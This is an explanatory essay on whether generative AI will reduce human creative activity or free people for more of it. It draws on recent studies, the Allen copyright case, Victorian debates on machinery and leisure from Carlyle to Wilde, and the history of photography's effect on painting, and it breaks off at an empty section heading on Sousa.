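# Will AI that does creative work reduce human creative activity, or free people for more of it?

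## What is the claim that AI will free people for creative work?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music, video or computer code on request. Its spread since 2022 has revived an old argument about machines and leisure. Some people expect AI to take over dull work and leave everyone more time to write, paint, compose and invent. Others expect it to take over the creative work itself, along with the audience and income. Oscar Wilde held the hopeful view about machinery in 1891, and Doyle applies his argument to AI in *Did Oscar Wilde predict the age of AI?*

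### Creative activity and how to count it

Creative activity means making something new that the maker intends to have value, whether or not anyone pays for it. Examples include writing a novel, writing a song for a friend's wedding, and finding a new proof in geometry.

The definition of creative work concerns the person as well as the thing made. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) distinguishes creativity in the work, meaning that it is original and valuable, from creative agency, meaning that a person's own judgement shaped it. The two used to occur together, but with generative AI a person can put their name to an original and valuable picture despite having had little to do with how it was made.

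There are four ways to measure a society's creative activity: the hours people spend on it, the number of people who take part, the number of works they make, and the variety of those works. One can rise while another falls. Suppose a town has ten amateur writers, each of whom spends five hours a week on fiction and finishes one story a month. Two years after a story generator becomes available, forty people produce stories, each spending one hour a week and finishing four stories a month. Participation has quadrupled and output has risen from 10 stories a month to 160, but total hours have fallen from 50 a week to 40. If most of the newcomers accept the generator's usual plots, the stories are also less varied than before. Whether the town has become more creative depends on which measure is used.

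### The offloading argument

The hopeful view rests on a familiar habit called cognitive offloading. In *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert described it as physical action that changes a task so that it demands less of the mind, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. More loosely, the term covers the use of any tool or outside aid to reduce the mental work of a task, including notebooks, maps and calculators.

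The offloading argument adds that handing work to machines frees time and attention, which people then spend on creative or higher pursuits. Companies that sell AI tools often make this argument. Fortune (2025) reported a version from Elisabeth Zornes, an executive at the design-software company Autodesk. She said Autodesk's AI tools took about two years off development at the carmaker Rivian by letting it test designs in digital wind tunnels instead of with clay models. In this account, workers can turn to more creative projects as AI takes on such lower-level tasks. Zornes reported the time saved as a result, but the creative projects only as a possibility. It is also not obvious that shaping a car in clay is a lower-level task.

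*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) is more guarded. According to that paper, offloading at work can increase the volume and speed of output and, "in principle", let workers redirect attention from routine execution to creative and strategic work. The qualification is there for a reason, because the argument is a chain of five claims:

1. A machine takes over routine work.
2. This saves the person time or attention.
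3. The person keeps the saving.
4. The person spends it on creative work.
5. The person's skill and wish to create survive the change.

If any of these fails, the conclusion does not follow. The machine may take over the interesting part of the job and leave the worker the routine part. Checking its draft may take as long as writing one. An employer may fill the time saved with more of the same work, and a worker who gets that time off may spend it watching television.

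The claim about skill is the hardest to judge, because any damage to skill would appear slowly. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, says in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026) that people need expertise to tell whether an AI is right, and that they gain it through the effort that AI lets them skip. Gilbert, interviewed for the same article, doubts that AI will cause widespread loss of skill. He points out that critics said similar things about Google and television, and that maps gave people less reason to memorise routes but didn't remove their ability to do so. Losing the reason could still reduce creative activity, since people who can draw but no longer see a reason to will not draw much.

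### The opposing argument

On 29 March 2024 the fantasy author and artist Joanna Maciejewska complained on X that AI was going in the wrong direction. "I want AI to do my laundry and dishes," she wrote, so that she could make art and write. Instead, she saw AI doing the art and writing and leaving her the housework. According to Upworthy's *Author explains why AI should do mundane jobs instead of art*, the post got nearly three million views in under a week. She added the next day that she was not asking for a laundry robot. She wanted AI to take over tasks people hate, such as doing taxes, and leave alone the ones they love.

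Maciejewska objects to the first claim in the chain, that the machine takes the routine part. Ten years earlier that claim had looked safe. Jones (2023), in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*, contrasts two appearances by Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, at the same conference. In 2014 he said that computers and humans were good at very different things, and that computers were nowhere near handling cases that needed judgement, creativity or empathy. In 2023 he said, "Creativity has been easier for AI than people thought." One reply to Maciejewska said that art and writing had turned out to be easier for AI than washing dishes.

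*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also gives a more principled reason to think generative AI differs from earlier technologies. Earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left users to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI can do the composing too. The paper treats the resulting harm as a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support. The psychological counterpart is cognitive surrender, a term from the researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) explains it as adopting an AI's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny, and so giving up control of the reasoning instead of delegating one piece of it. By this definition, a songwriter who asks for a complete lyric and signs it without much thought has surrendered, while one who only looks up a rhyme has delegated a small part of the work.

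Still, Maciejewska's remark conflates AI doing creative work with people doing less of it. People can still write novels even if a machine can write them too. AI would reduce her writing only if she handed some of it over, lost the readers and income that make it possible, or stopped wanting to write. Evidence that one of these happens is not evidence that the others do.

AI also does work that people don't love. Pillay's first examples of what people now use it for are wedding toasts and tax returns. A tax return is the sort of chore Maciejewska wanted to lose, while a wedding toast is a small piece of creative writing. The same person may hand over both in one week, so the gain and the loss have to be counted together.

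### A formula for the gain and the loss

For one person, the sum is:

**change in weekly creative hours = s × k × c − d**

Here *s* is the number of hours a week that AI saves a person on other work, *k* is the share of those hours the person keeps, and *c* is the share of the kept hours they spend creating. *d* is the number of creative hours the person gives up or hands to AI, not counting any they put back into other creative work.

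The numbers below are invented and only show how the formula behaves.

| Case | s | k | c | d | Change in creative hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps some of the saving, gives up no creative work | 5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| The same person, but gives up one creative hour | 5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Keeps the whole saving | 5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Keeps the whole saving and creates for half of it | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 | +1.5 |

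Saved time shrinks twice before it becomes creative time, while a lost creative hour counts in full. With *k* at 0.4 and *c* at 0.1, an hour saved yields about two and a half minutes of creating, and five hours yield 12 minutes. AI would have to save this person 25 hours a week to make up for one creative hour lost.

The formula measures only hours, not the number or variety of works. It has no terms for skill or the wish to create, although both affect the other terms over time. For example, someone who has lost interest will have a lower *c* and a higher *d* next year. The value of *d* can also be negative. Cao points out that people with no training can now make complex images, musical sketches and short films. Someone who made nothing before and now spends Sunday evenings on animations has gained creative hours even though AI saved them no time elsewhere.

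### What generative AI can do in late 2026

How large *d* can become depends partly on how much creative work AI can do well, which in writing is a good deal. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared three language models with 28 trained writers, nearly all from American graduate writing programmes. The writers and models produced passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, and judges compared them without knowing which were human. When the models had only instructions and examples, the expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on each author's complete works, and the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. The 131 lay judges preferred AI writing both before and after fine-tuning. The study tested only short imitations of existing voices,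 not whether AI can invent a voice and sustain it through a novel, but the models were competing with writers who had publications and prizes.

Cao cites a 2026 music study by Chen and Collins in which listeners could not always tell AI pieces from human ones and gave both similar ratings for aesthetic experience and emotional communication. Image generators could produce a competition winner as early as 2022, and newer ones let a user revise a picture by asking for changes in plain English. In mathematics, AI systems now prove new theorems, including some that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

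### Does directing a generator count as creating?

When AI makes a picture, someone still has to ask for it. People disagree about whether asking is a creative activity, and every count of how much people create depends on the answer.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known case against AI art in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (The New Yorker, August 2024). He proposed that art results from making many choices. A ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand, while a hundred-word prompt, the instruction a user types, takes about a hundred. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, considered artists' anger well warranted but rejected Chiang's conclusion, arguing that AI art is real art, though not a revolution.

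Chiang's count of choices works less well for people who prompt at length. Jason Allen, who made the 2022 competition winner with the image generator Midjourney, said that he entered prompts at least 624 times. Each prompt returned four images, or roughly 2,500 in all. Allen has not disclosed the prompts, but if they averaged sixteen words, he typed about ten thousand words, as many as in Chiang's short story. Many prompts were presumably small revisions of the one before, so he made fewer new choices than that, but it is still hard to call the effort trivial.

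Allen tried to register the picture for copyright, was refused, and sued. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argued that authorship depends on control rather than effort. It gave the example of an art collector, who does not become the author of a painting by giving the painter general directions and turning down several attempts. It also argued that nothing in the record suggested Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th, and that each time he could only take the whole image or try again. Allen relied on an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court allowed copyright in a photograph, and argued that a machine's involvement does not rule out authorship. The Office agreed with that principle but replied that the photographer in that case had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light.

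This reasoning depends on how the 2022 software worked. The brief excludes newer models that can edit an image step by step, and the Office's 2025 report, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025), limited its view of prompts to "current generally available technology". Allen's case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Chinese law is already more favorable to people who use prompts. National Law Review's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* (2025) reports that the court accepts copyright in AI images if the user can document creative effort, including the prompts and the process of selection and revision.

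Copyright determines who owns a picture, which is a narrower question than whether its maker was being creative. The Copyright Office accepted that prompting may involve creativity but denied that this made Allen the author of the image. Lay opinion seems to be similar. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite a study of 432 people, who thought that AI art takes creativity and effort but not skill, and who were most inclined to credit the user and the artists whose work was used as training data.

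Cao's test is whether a person's reasons develop during the work, change its course, and leave the person able to reject the system's default direction. This test suits the question better than a count of prompts or a ruling on ownership. Someone who types one line and posts the first result barely meets it. Allen probably does, although Cao warns that a person can prompt and select at length and still stay mostly within the possibilities the system has supplied.

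Surveys and sales records rarely contain enough detail to apply such a test, and the totals can change substantially depending on whether directing a generator counts as creative work. An illustrator who used to draw for six hours a week and now spends two hours directing a generator has lost four creative hours if directing counts and six if it does not. The same choice can determine whether people who began publishing only after the tools appeared are counted at all.

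## What did Victorian writers argue about machines, leisure and art?

The offloading argument is much older than computers. Six writers, five in Britain and one in the United States, argued between 1829 and 1891 over what machinery would do to people's minds, time and art. They mainly disagreed about two things. Some thought that people create in their leisure, so machines help by shortening the working day, while others thought that people create in their work, so a machine can take the creative activity away. They also disagreed about whether machines can free anyone while a few people own them. Thomas Carlyle and Timothy Walker, who began the exchange, wrote before Victoria came to the throne in 1837.

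### Aristotle's shuttle

The hope that machines would free people from labour goes back to the fourth century BC, when Aristotle imagined tools that could do their work on command. In the first book of the *Politics*, he wrote that if a shuttle could weave by itself and a plectrum could play the lyre, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. He was explaining why households had slaves, not predicting that they would do without them. But the passage can also be read as an argument that automatic machinery could end slavery, and Karl Marx quoted it in *Capital* (1867) while discussing machines and the working day.

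One of Aristotle's two imaginary tools makes music. Later versions of the argument usually gave machines only the weaving.

### Carlyle and Walker

In *Signs of the Times* (*Edinburgh Review*, 1829), Carlyle called his own period the Age of Machinery. He granted that a given amount of labour now fed, clothed and housed people better than before. He also noticed that wealth was gathering in fewer hands and widening the gap between rich and poor, but he left that problem to the political economists. His complaint was that people had grown "mechanical in head and in heart, as well as in hand". They had lost faith in individual effort and expected institutions and procedures to do everything.

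Machinery in this sense covers far more than engines, including the royal academies that Europe had in place of Raphaels and Mozarts, and a book trade so organised that machinery, as he put it, largely wrote and sold the books as well as printing them. His closest example to cognitive offloading is the calculus of Lagrange and Laplace, which he compared to a mill where the user puts in the factors, turns the handle and gets the true product with no further effort. He thought the results were wonderful, but that skill in working the apparatus was replacing natural genius.

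Carlyle offered examples rather than evidence, and some of them now look weak. He wrote that no Newton now discovered the system of the world by silent meditation, but within ten years Charles Darwin was working out natural selection in private notebooks. Calculus is also a poor example of a tool that empties the mind, because mathematicians who no longer needed a new geometrical construction for each problem went on to harder problems. That leaves Carlyle's hypothesis that people who rely on mechanical aids in one activity become less willing to rely on themselves in others. If it is right, a person could keep all the time a machine saves and still create less.

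Walker, a young American, replied in the *North American Review* in 1831. *Perfect Slaves* (Cardoso, 2008) quotes the central passage. Walker argued that people must divide their time between their bodily wants and their "better nature", so the more work they can get out of inert matter, the more time they will have for their minds. If machines met every bodily need, he saw "nothing to hinder" everyone from taking up philosophy, poetry or art.

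This is nearly the modern offloading argument. Its weak point is "nothing to hinder", because removing an obstacle does not give anyone a reason to write poetry or teach them how. Walker also said little about who would get the freed time. He admitted that new machines put many people out of work before they could do anything else, but called this a "temporary inconvenience". Cardoso imagines a cynical reader asking why those people did not take up poetry or philosophy.

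Workers displaced by machines probably had time but no income. Suppose a weaver loses a sixty-hour-a-week job to a power loom. In the formula for creative hours given earlier, *s* is 60 and *k* is 1, because the weaver keeps all the time saved, yet hardly anyone would call those hours leisure. The hopeful reading of the formula holds only if the person's living is secure.

### Mill's doubt

In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill doubted whether mechanical inventions had so far lightened anyone's daily toil. He wrote that they had allowed a larger population to live the same life of drudgery, helped manufacturers and others make fortunes, and added to the comforts of the middle classes. The passage comes from his chapter on the stationary state, an economy in which capital and population have stopped growing. He argued that people in such an economy would keep inventing,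 but their improvements would finally have the "legitimate effect" of shortening labour.

If a hundred people each work twelve hours a day to make the cloth they need, and a new loom halves the labour each yard takes, they can make the same cloth in six hours each or twice as much in twelve. Or their village can grow until wool is so scarce that getting enough of it takes up the six hours saved. The loom allows all three outcomes, but Mill thought that only the last two, which save no hours, had happened so far.

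*Historical Overview Jevons Paradox Literature*, by Polimeni, Mayumi and colleagues, quotes Mill's passage as background to the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource leads people to use more of it in total. William Stanley Jevons made the argument about coal in 1865. In Mill's version, the resource is human labour.

Mill's explanation depended partly on population growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* presents the passage as a sign of how far Malthusian pressures, the tendency of population to grow until it absorbs any gain in output, dominated economists' thinking until late in the century. That part of his argument is dated, because birth rates and working hours later fell in industrial countries. His other condition for progress, "just institutions", does not depend on Malthus's theory.

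### Creativity inside the work

Walker took it for granted that people write poems and philosophise after work. John Ruskin, the art critic, disagreed in *The Nature of Gothic*, a chapter of *The Stones of Venice* (1851–53). He wrote that an employer can teach a man to cut a straight line or copy given forms quickly and precisely, but if asked to think of a better form, the man will hesitate and probably make a mistake. Ruskin thought the mistake was worthwhile because the man had until then been only a machine, "an animated tool". Aristotle had similarly described the slave as a living tool.

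By this account, a job can do the damage without any engine, by demanding a machine's precision from a person. Ruskin described workers who fixed all their attention on their fingertips for ten hours a day, until the work wore out both sight and soul and left only the heart to enjoy the fireside in the evening. He therefore doubted that leisure could make up for such work, since workers would come home with minds that had gone unused all day. Walker could have answered that machines would shorten the working day, and Ruskin's objection would be much weaker if people worked only two hours.

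Ruskin's other objection applies even to workers who aren't tired. He compared the English glassmakers of his own day, whose work was accurate and uniform, with the old Venetian glassmaker, who did not care whether his edges were sharp but invented a new design for every glass. The English workshop would produce more glasses but fewer designs, and giving its workers more free time would not bring the lost designs back.

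William Morris based his politics on this idea. He was a poet and designer whose firm made wallpaper, textiles and furniture, and by 1884, when he gave the lecture "Useful Work versus Useless Toil", he was also a socialist. He said work is worth doing if it carries hope of rest, of a useful product and of pleasure in the work itself. He thought this pleasure was largely creative, since a person making something by choice uses memory and imagination as well as muscle.

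Morris's main historical example was what he called popular art, the ornament that ordinary workmen once added to the things they made. They added it because they wanted variety in their day, and often nobody could tell where the useful part of the job ended and the ornament began. He thought commerce had killed this art. Customers now paid extra for ornament, and workmen produced it under orders.

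This affects how creative hours are counted. Suppose a potter works fifty hours a week and spends five of them scratching a different pattern on each jar. A survey that counts art only in free time would record no creative hours. If a press then takes over the jars and the potter spends two hours a week sketching, the survey would record a gain of two hours, although the potter has lost three. In the formula, the five hours of ornament belong in *d*, the creative hours a person gives up. Ruskin and Morris were in effect saying that *d* had been large and that nobody had counted it.

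Morris called machines miracles of ingenuity and wanted people to use them to cut unattractive labour to a minimum. But he would have used part of the time saved to make the remaining work pleasanter. He admitted that this would make the working day much longer than it could be if people were willing to go on working in a hurried, dirty way. He also expected that once people no longer feared poverty, they would restrict machinery because they would find thoughtful handiwork more attractive. He thought people could do rough jobs in short turns, and should leave a job undone if it was still a torment.

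There are reasons to distrust Morris's history. The medieval cathedrals and carved chests that survive are probably better than most of what people made then, and most people worked on the land, where tasks like threshing and carrying water produced no ornament. Handmade goods were also expensive, and Morris's own firm sold them mainly to the well-off. His prediction has held up better, at least in part. Many people with secure incomes knit jumpers and build furniture at home, although factories make both more cheaply. But they have not restricted the factories, and they mostly do these things outside their jobs.

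The dispute matters to people who make art for a living. AI that shortens the office day could give an office worker who paints on Sundays more time to paint without taking away any creative work. But an illustrator whose employer starts using an image generator loses creative hours at work, and gets them back only if the employer or someone else pays for the illustrator's free time.

### Who owns the machine?

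Morris and Wilde disagreed about work, but both thought the community should own the machines. Morris argued that so-called labour-saving machines raised profits while turning skilled workers into unskilled ones, making jobs less secure and making the people who tended them work harder. He wanted the community to take over land and factories as well as machinery.

In *The Soul of Man under Socialism* (1891), Wilde imagines a man who owns a machine that does the work of five hundred. The five hundred lose their jobs, go hungry and take to thieving. The owner keeps everything the machine produces, which is five hundred times what he should have and probably far more than he wants. "Were that machine the property of all," Wilde writes, "every one would benefit by it." In his view, ownership alone determines whether the machine brings starvation or leisure.

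The example leaves out that competing manufacturers cut their prices, so some of the gain reaches customers, and that displaced workers may find other jobs. Laws can also shorten the working day without changing ownership. In 1847, a year before Mill published his doubt, Parliament limited women and young people in British textile mills to ten hours a day. Public ownership does not guarantee free time either, because a state can set production targets as demanding as any manufacturer's. Wilde himself warned that if socialism meant governments with economic power over everyone, people would be worse off than before, and he insisted that all work must be voluntary.

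The five hundred workers need some way to claim part of the saving. Common ownership is one such way, and the others fall under what Mill called just institutions. The claim that machines free nobody without a change in ownership is therefore too strong.

### Wilde's division between the useful and the beautiful

Wilde proposed that the community use machines to make useful things, while individuals made beautiful ones. He wanted machines to work the coal mines, stoke the steamers, clean the streets and run messages on wet days. He scorned the idea that manual labour was dignified. He wrote that nobody could sweep a slushy crossing with dignity for eight hours in an east wind, and that to sweep it with joy would be appalling.

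The plan assumes that machines will not make art, since Wilde thought that a work of art is the unique result of a unique temperament. He also thought that an artist who tries to supply what other people want stops being an artist. Machines make things to order, so on this view their products can be useful but not beautiful in the way that art is.

Generative AI undermines Wilde's plan but not his definition of art. A follower of Wilde can still deny that machine-written prose is art, since no temperament produced it. But Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that expert readers can prefer it to a trained writer's prose, and the definition does little to help a novelist whose readers switch to machine-written books. In Wilde's plan, beautiful things were the only products people would have to make themselves, but machines can now make them too.

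Some of Wilde's argument still holds. His case for giving street-sweeping to machines doesn't depend on any assumption about art, and neither does his case for creating for one's own pleasure, provided that one's living is secure. His ideal artist works alone, without regard to the neighbours, and so loses nothing if a machine writes sonnets too. His argument about property, in which one machine puts five hundred people out of work, can now apply to illustrators and translators as well.

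The expectation that more machinery will leave art to people does not hold. Whether people still make art then depends on whether they want to, and Wilde is of limited help on that question because his ideal artist is unusual in working without regard for an audience. Shakespeare, whom Wilde named among those who had realised themselves, wrote for paying audiences, and Wilde's own comedy *Lady Windermere's Fan* opened in the West End in 1892. Artists who want an audience face competition from machines in a way that Wilde's solitary artist does not.

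Wilde did not expect everyone to create, even under his version of socialism. He wrote that while machines worked, humanity might amuse itself, enjoy cultivated leisure, make beautiful things, read beautiful things, or simply contemplate the world. Of these, only making beautiful things is creative activity in the sense used here. Wilde wanted people to be free and would have counted time spent in contemplation as a success, so his utopia could succeed on his own terms with very little new art.

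### Greek slaves and men of private means

Wilde cited ancient Greece as evidence that leisure produces culture. He agreed with the Greeks that civilisation requires slaves, because culture becomes almost impossible unless someone does the ugly and uninteresting work. But he thought human slavery wrong, insecure and demoralising, so he argued that machines must be the slaves.

Greek history supports him less than he thought. If freedom from labour were enough to produce art, Sparta should have outdone Athens. Helots, a subject population, farmed the land for Spartan citizens, who spent their time mostly on military training and left little art or literature in the classical period.

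Much of the art of Athens came from working craftsmen. The surviving accounts for the Erechtheion, a temple on the Acropolis, list slaves alongside citizens and resident foreigners among the masons who fluted its columns. Aristotle would have denied artisans citizenship in his ideal city, and he thought that masters who could leave their slaves to a steward should take up politics or philosophy. Plato also came from a rich family, so Greek philosophy fits Wilde's argument fairly well, but Greek stone-carving is a better example for Ruskin and Morris.

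Wilde's other evidence was a list of great men who had managed to isolate themselves from the claims of others: Darwin, Keats, the scholar Ernest Renan and the novelist Gustave Flaubert. Elsewhere in the essay he named Byron, Shelley, Browning, Hugo and Baudelaire as men with private means who had never done a day's work for hire. Darwin is his best example, since he lived on family money and in his autobiography counted not having to earn his bread among his advantages. Keats is a bad example because he trained as an apothecary and surgeon and was short of money for much of his brief adult life. Baudelaire spent years in debt and earned what he could from reviews and translations.

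The larger problem is that the list gives the incomes of successful people only. In an invented example, a country has 50,000 people with private means and ten million without, and each group produces fifty memorable writers. A person with private means is then 200 times as likely as anyone else to become a memorable writer, but 999 in every 1,000 people with private means still do not become one.

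If leisure alone explained the advantage, giving everyone leisure would raise the number of memorable writers from 100 to about 10,000. But people with private means also had better schooling, more books and friends who knew publishers, and machines that did the laundry would not provide these. Wilde admitted that the individualism of people with property was not usually of a fine kind.

Paid work did not always prevent creative work either. Mill wrote the *Principles* while working for the East India Company, and Anthony Trollope wrote many of his novels before leaving for his job at the Post Office. Both had fairly comfortable jobs, and a coal miner could not have done the same after a shift underground. Wilde's examples make it plausible that exhausting work and poverty stop many people from creating, but they give much less reason to think that most people would create without those obstacles.

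### Coons and the computer

The same hope reappeared with computers. In *Computer-Aided Design* (1966), Steven Coons, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described how a designer begins with a vague idea and learns what the problem is while trying to solve it. He wrote that exciting moments of discovery come between long stretches of dull, repetitive work. He proposed giving this work to a computer so that the designer would be free to innovate, by which he meant connecting ideas that nobody had connected before.

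His demonstration was Sketchpad, a drawing program that Ivan Sutherland wrote at MIT. A designer could sketch a rough six-sided figure on the screen with a light pen, move its corners on to a circle and tell the computer to make the sides equal. This produced a regular hexagon, which the computer could repeat across the screen. A designer had to draw a rivet only once, so the program saved work that few people would miss.

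Coons went further in a talk to artists and designers the same year. According to *Generative Craft* (Cardoso, 2009), he promised artists "perfect slaves" that would handle the dirty work of dealing with materials. Wilde had used the same metaphor, but to argue for socialism, which Coons did not do. Coons's economic worry in the design article was that a computer cost about ten dollars a minute, so a designer who stopped to think was wasting money. He proposed letting many users share one machine.

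Cardoso objects that this picture treats making as a step that comes after the creative work. He traces it to the Renaissance architect Leon Battista Alberti, who assigned the ideas of a building to the architect and its construction to a craftsman. Cardoso thinks designers also find ideas by handling materials, and Ruskin would have agreed. Whether Rivian's car designers lost anything by giving up clay models depends on how much they used to discover by shaping the clay.

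People can also misjudge which work is routine. In his earlier paper, Cardoso draws on Judith McGaw's history of American papermaking between 1827 and 1885. Mill owners called the women's jobs unskilled, which helped justify low wages, even though machines could not do those jobs. A label like "noncreative" can likewise reflect who does the work and what they earn.

Wilde divided work between people and machines by kind of product, whereas Coons divided the work within each task. In a mathematical proof, for example, Coons gave the strategy to the person and the details to the machine. This is more realistic than Wilde's division, because most creative work contains some drudgery. But Coons based his division on what people and computers were each good at in 1966, and AI systems can now supply a proof's strategy as well as its details. Morris and Maciejewska would base the division on what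 people want to do themselves. That kind of division does not change each time machines improve, although people still need the power to stop employers and customers from overriding it.

In *The Architecture Machine*, the architect Nicholas Negroponte (1970) rejected the relation of master and slave between designer and computer. He wanted a partnership between two associates, both able and eager to improve themselves. The machines he had in mind would be intelligent and would help to shape buildings and cities, so the human designer would share the creative work with them.

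## Did photography and recorded sound reduce the making of pictures and music?

The machines in the Victorian debate mostly spun, wove or hauled, but others invented in the same century did creative work. The daguerreotype, the first widely used kind of photograph, arrived in 1839 and made accurate likenesses without a painter. By 1900 phonographs and player pianos were making music in homes where nobody could play an instrument. Critics expected each machine to ruin the art it imitated. Some of their predictions can be checked against surviving counts and exhibition records. Professionals and amateurs fared differently, however, and photography and recorded sound also led to new kinds of art.

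### What critics of photography predicted

Popular accounts often begin with a poorly supported story that the painter Paul Delaroche saw a daguerreotype and declared, "From today, painting is dead." *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), which calls text-to-image generation "the new photography", repeats the story as fact. The earliest known mention of the remark is in a book on photography that Gaston Tissandier published in 1874, eighteen years after Delaroche died. Delaroche kept painting until his death, as Photo Museum Ireland's *From today, painting is dead* points out.

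In his review of the 1859 Salon, France's main art exhibition, the poet Charles Baudelaire warned that if people let photography do some of art's work, it would "soon supplant or corrupt it altogether". Hertzmann's *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018) quotes the passage and describes two calmer views from the period. Some people thought photographs were useful to painters only as reference material, and others thought photography might become as important an art as painting. Baudelaire dismissed the second view. In the longer extract in Leicaphilia's *Charles Baudelaire Hates Photography*, he calls the photographic industry a refuge for painters too untalented or too lazy to finish their studies.

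No count can settle whether photography corrupted taste. Whether it supplanted painters is a question about numbers, and there is some evidence on that.

### Painters and photographers for hire

Photography most threatened painters of portrait miniatures, whose small likenesses, made to fit in a brooch or a pocket, served much the same purpose as a daguerreotype. Menick's *An Air of Vengeance* draws on the photography historians Aaron Scharf and Hans Rooseboom. Scharf names several miniaturists who switched to photography as early as 1841. Others moved to different kinds of painting or coloured photographs by hand. Fine Books Magazine's *Creative Destruction and the Photography Revolution* reports that most portrait painters eventually found work as colourists.

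This reversed the division of labour that Coons later proposed for designers. The camera did the drawing, which took years to learn, and the painter filled in the colour. A critic of the 1850s, quoted in Purple Motes' *Rapid rise of commercial photography* (2008), approved, saying that many inferior miniaturists could mix pleasing tints but could not draw a head, so their coloured photographs were far better than anything they had painted alone. Customers gained, but a good miniaturist may have worked the same hours and spent fewer of them on creative work, because tinting a likeness involves fewer decisions than composing one.

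No one knows how many miniaturists lost their living. Rooseboom found hardly any figures on portrait painters or their earnings, and the few that exist suggest that Dutch miniature painting was declining before photography arrived. Miniatures came back in the 1890s, and for two decades the Royal Academy in London exhibited hundreds of them. Scharf attributes the revival to photographs becoming so ordinary that a painted miniature was a novelty. The exhibition lists do not show how many painters could make a living from miniatures.

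For photographers there are proper counts. Jay (1982), in *Women in Photography 1840-1900*, collected them from the census of England and Wales.

| Year | Men | Women | All photographers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1851 | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| 1861 | 2,789 | 168 | 2,957 |
| 1871 | 4,021 | 694 | 4,715 |
| 1881 | 5,352 | 1,309 | 6,661 |
| 1901 | 11,148 | 3,851 | 14,999 |
| 1911 | 11,899 | 5,016 | 16,915 |

Counting from 1851 exaggerates the growth, because patents were still holding the trade back in England. A licence to make daguerreotypes there cost about £200, or six years' wages for a semi-skilled worker. The boom began after a London photographer won a court case in December 1854 that freed a newer process from patent claims. But even between 1861 and 1901, the number of photographers rose fivefold, while the population grew by a little over 60%. Jay warns that the totals include some other studio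 workers and leave out people who took portraits as a sideline, including dentists and ice-cream sellers.

The new trade was difficult. Jensen's *Suicidal Competition* describes how American photography studios undercut one another between about 1860 and the mid-1880s until they had no profits left. Photographers themselves used the phrase in the title to describe this competition.

Most of these photographers probably did not take work from painters, because most of their customers could never have afforded a painter. Purple Motes concludes that photography mainly expanded the market for portraits without artistic ambitions. Painters with richer customers stayed busy for some time. Greenwald and Oosterlinck's *The Changing Faces of the Paris Salon* classifies about 136,000 paintings shown at the Salon between 1740 and 1881. Portraits made up 27% of them on average and about 40% from 1800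 to 1848. The overall average includes the eighteenth century, and a jury chose the pictures, so the lower figure does not show that photography reduced the share after 1848. In 1859, the year of Baudelaire's warning, the novelist Alexandre Dumas complained that the Salon was cluttered with portraits even though the jury had refused hundreds more.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Report on Occupations* counted 24,902 artists and art teachers and 27,029 photographers in 1900, six decades after the daguerreotype. Painting had survived as an occupation, and photography had become a slightly larger one, but a count for one year cannot show whether there would have been more painters without the camera. Census officials listed artists among the professions but photographers under manufacturing, so any total of creative workers based on their classification would leave photographers out.

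### New paths in painting

Painting changed a great deal after photography was introduced in 1839, and many writers credit the camera. According to Fine Books Magazine, photographs took over the accurate imitation of nature, so painters looked for something else to do. Hertzmann also argues that photography had a profound effect on painting. The dates are consistent with this, since Claude Monet painted *Impression, Sunrise*, which gave Impressionism its name, in 1872.

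But *Unlimited Editions* (2025) mentions another invention, the portable paint tube that John Rand introduced in 1841. It let artists carry bright, consistent colours outdoors and paint changing light on the spot, as the Impressionists did. The paint tube and the daguerreotype appeared within two years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. The Impressionists might have painted much as they did even without photographs to react against.

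Painters continued to depict appearances, and some used photography themselves. The journalist Roderick Conway Morris reports that Claude Monet owned at least four cameras, Paul Cézanne used a photograph for a self-portrait, and Edgar Degas was an early buyer of a portable Kodak. The Metropolitan Museum of Art describes the 1850s as a great decade for French photography, and many of the decade's leading photographers had trained as painters. If they painted less and photographed more, they spent fewer hours on painting, but their total creative hours may not have changed.

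### Amateur photographers

Jensen writes that almost all photographers were professionals during photography's first forty years. Some amateurs were among the forty or so people who founded the world's first photographic society in Paris in 1851. But the equipment was expensive, the chemistry was difficult, and in England even amateurs had to pay for a licence to use one of the main processes.

HistClo's *United States photographic industry* dates the spread of amateur photography to 1900, when Kodak introduced the Brownie, a simple box camera that sold for a dollar. The page gives no count of amateurs, but it is common knowledge that within a few decades ordinary families owned cameras and filled albums. Few of these people would otherwise have painted portraits, so their snapshots were mostly additional creative activity, if choosing where to stand and when to press the shutter counts as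 creative.

The number of pictures is a poor measure of creative activity. Menick cites Scharf's figure of 105 million photographs made in Great Britain by 1862. That is about 35,000 for each photographer in the 1861 census of England and Wales, so many of them must have been repeat prints of the same portraits. Photography may also have reduced amateur sketching, which a census of occupations would not record, because a tourist with a Brownie had less reason to carry a sketchbook.

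### Sousa's warning

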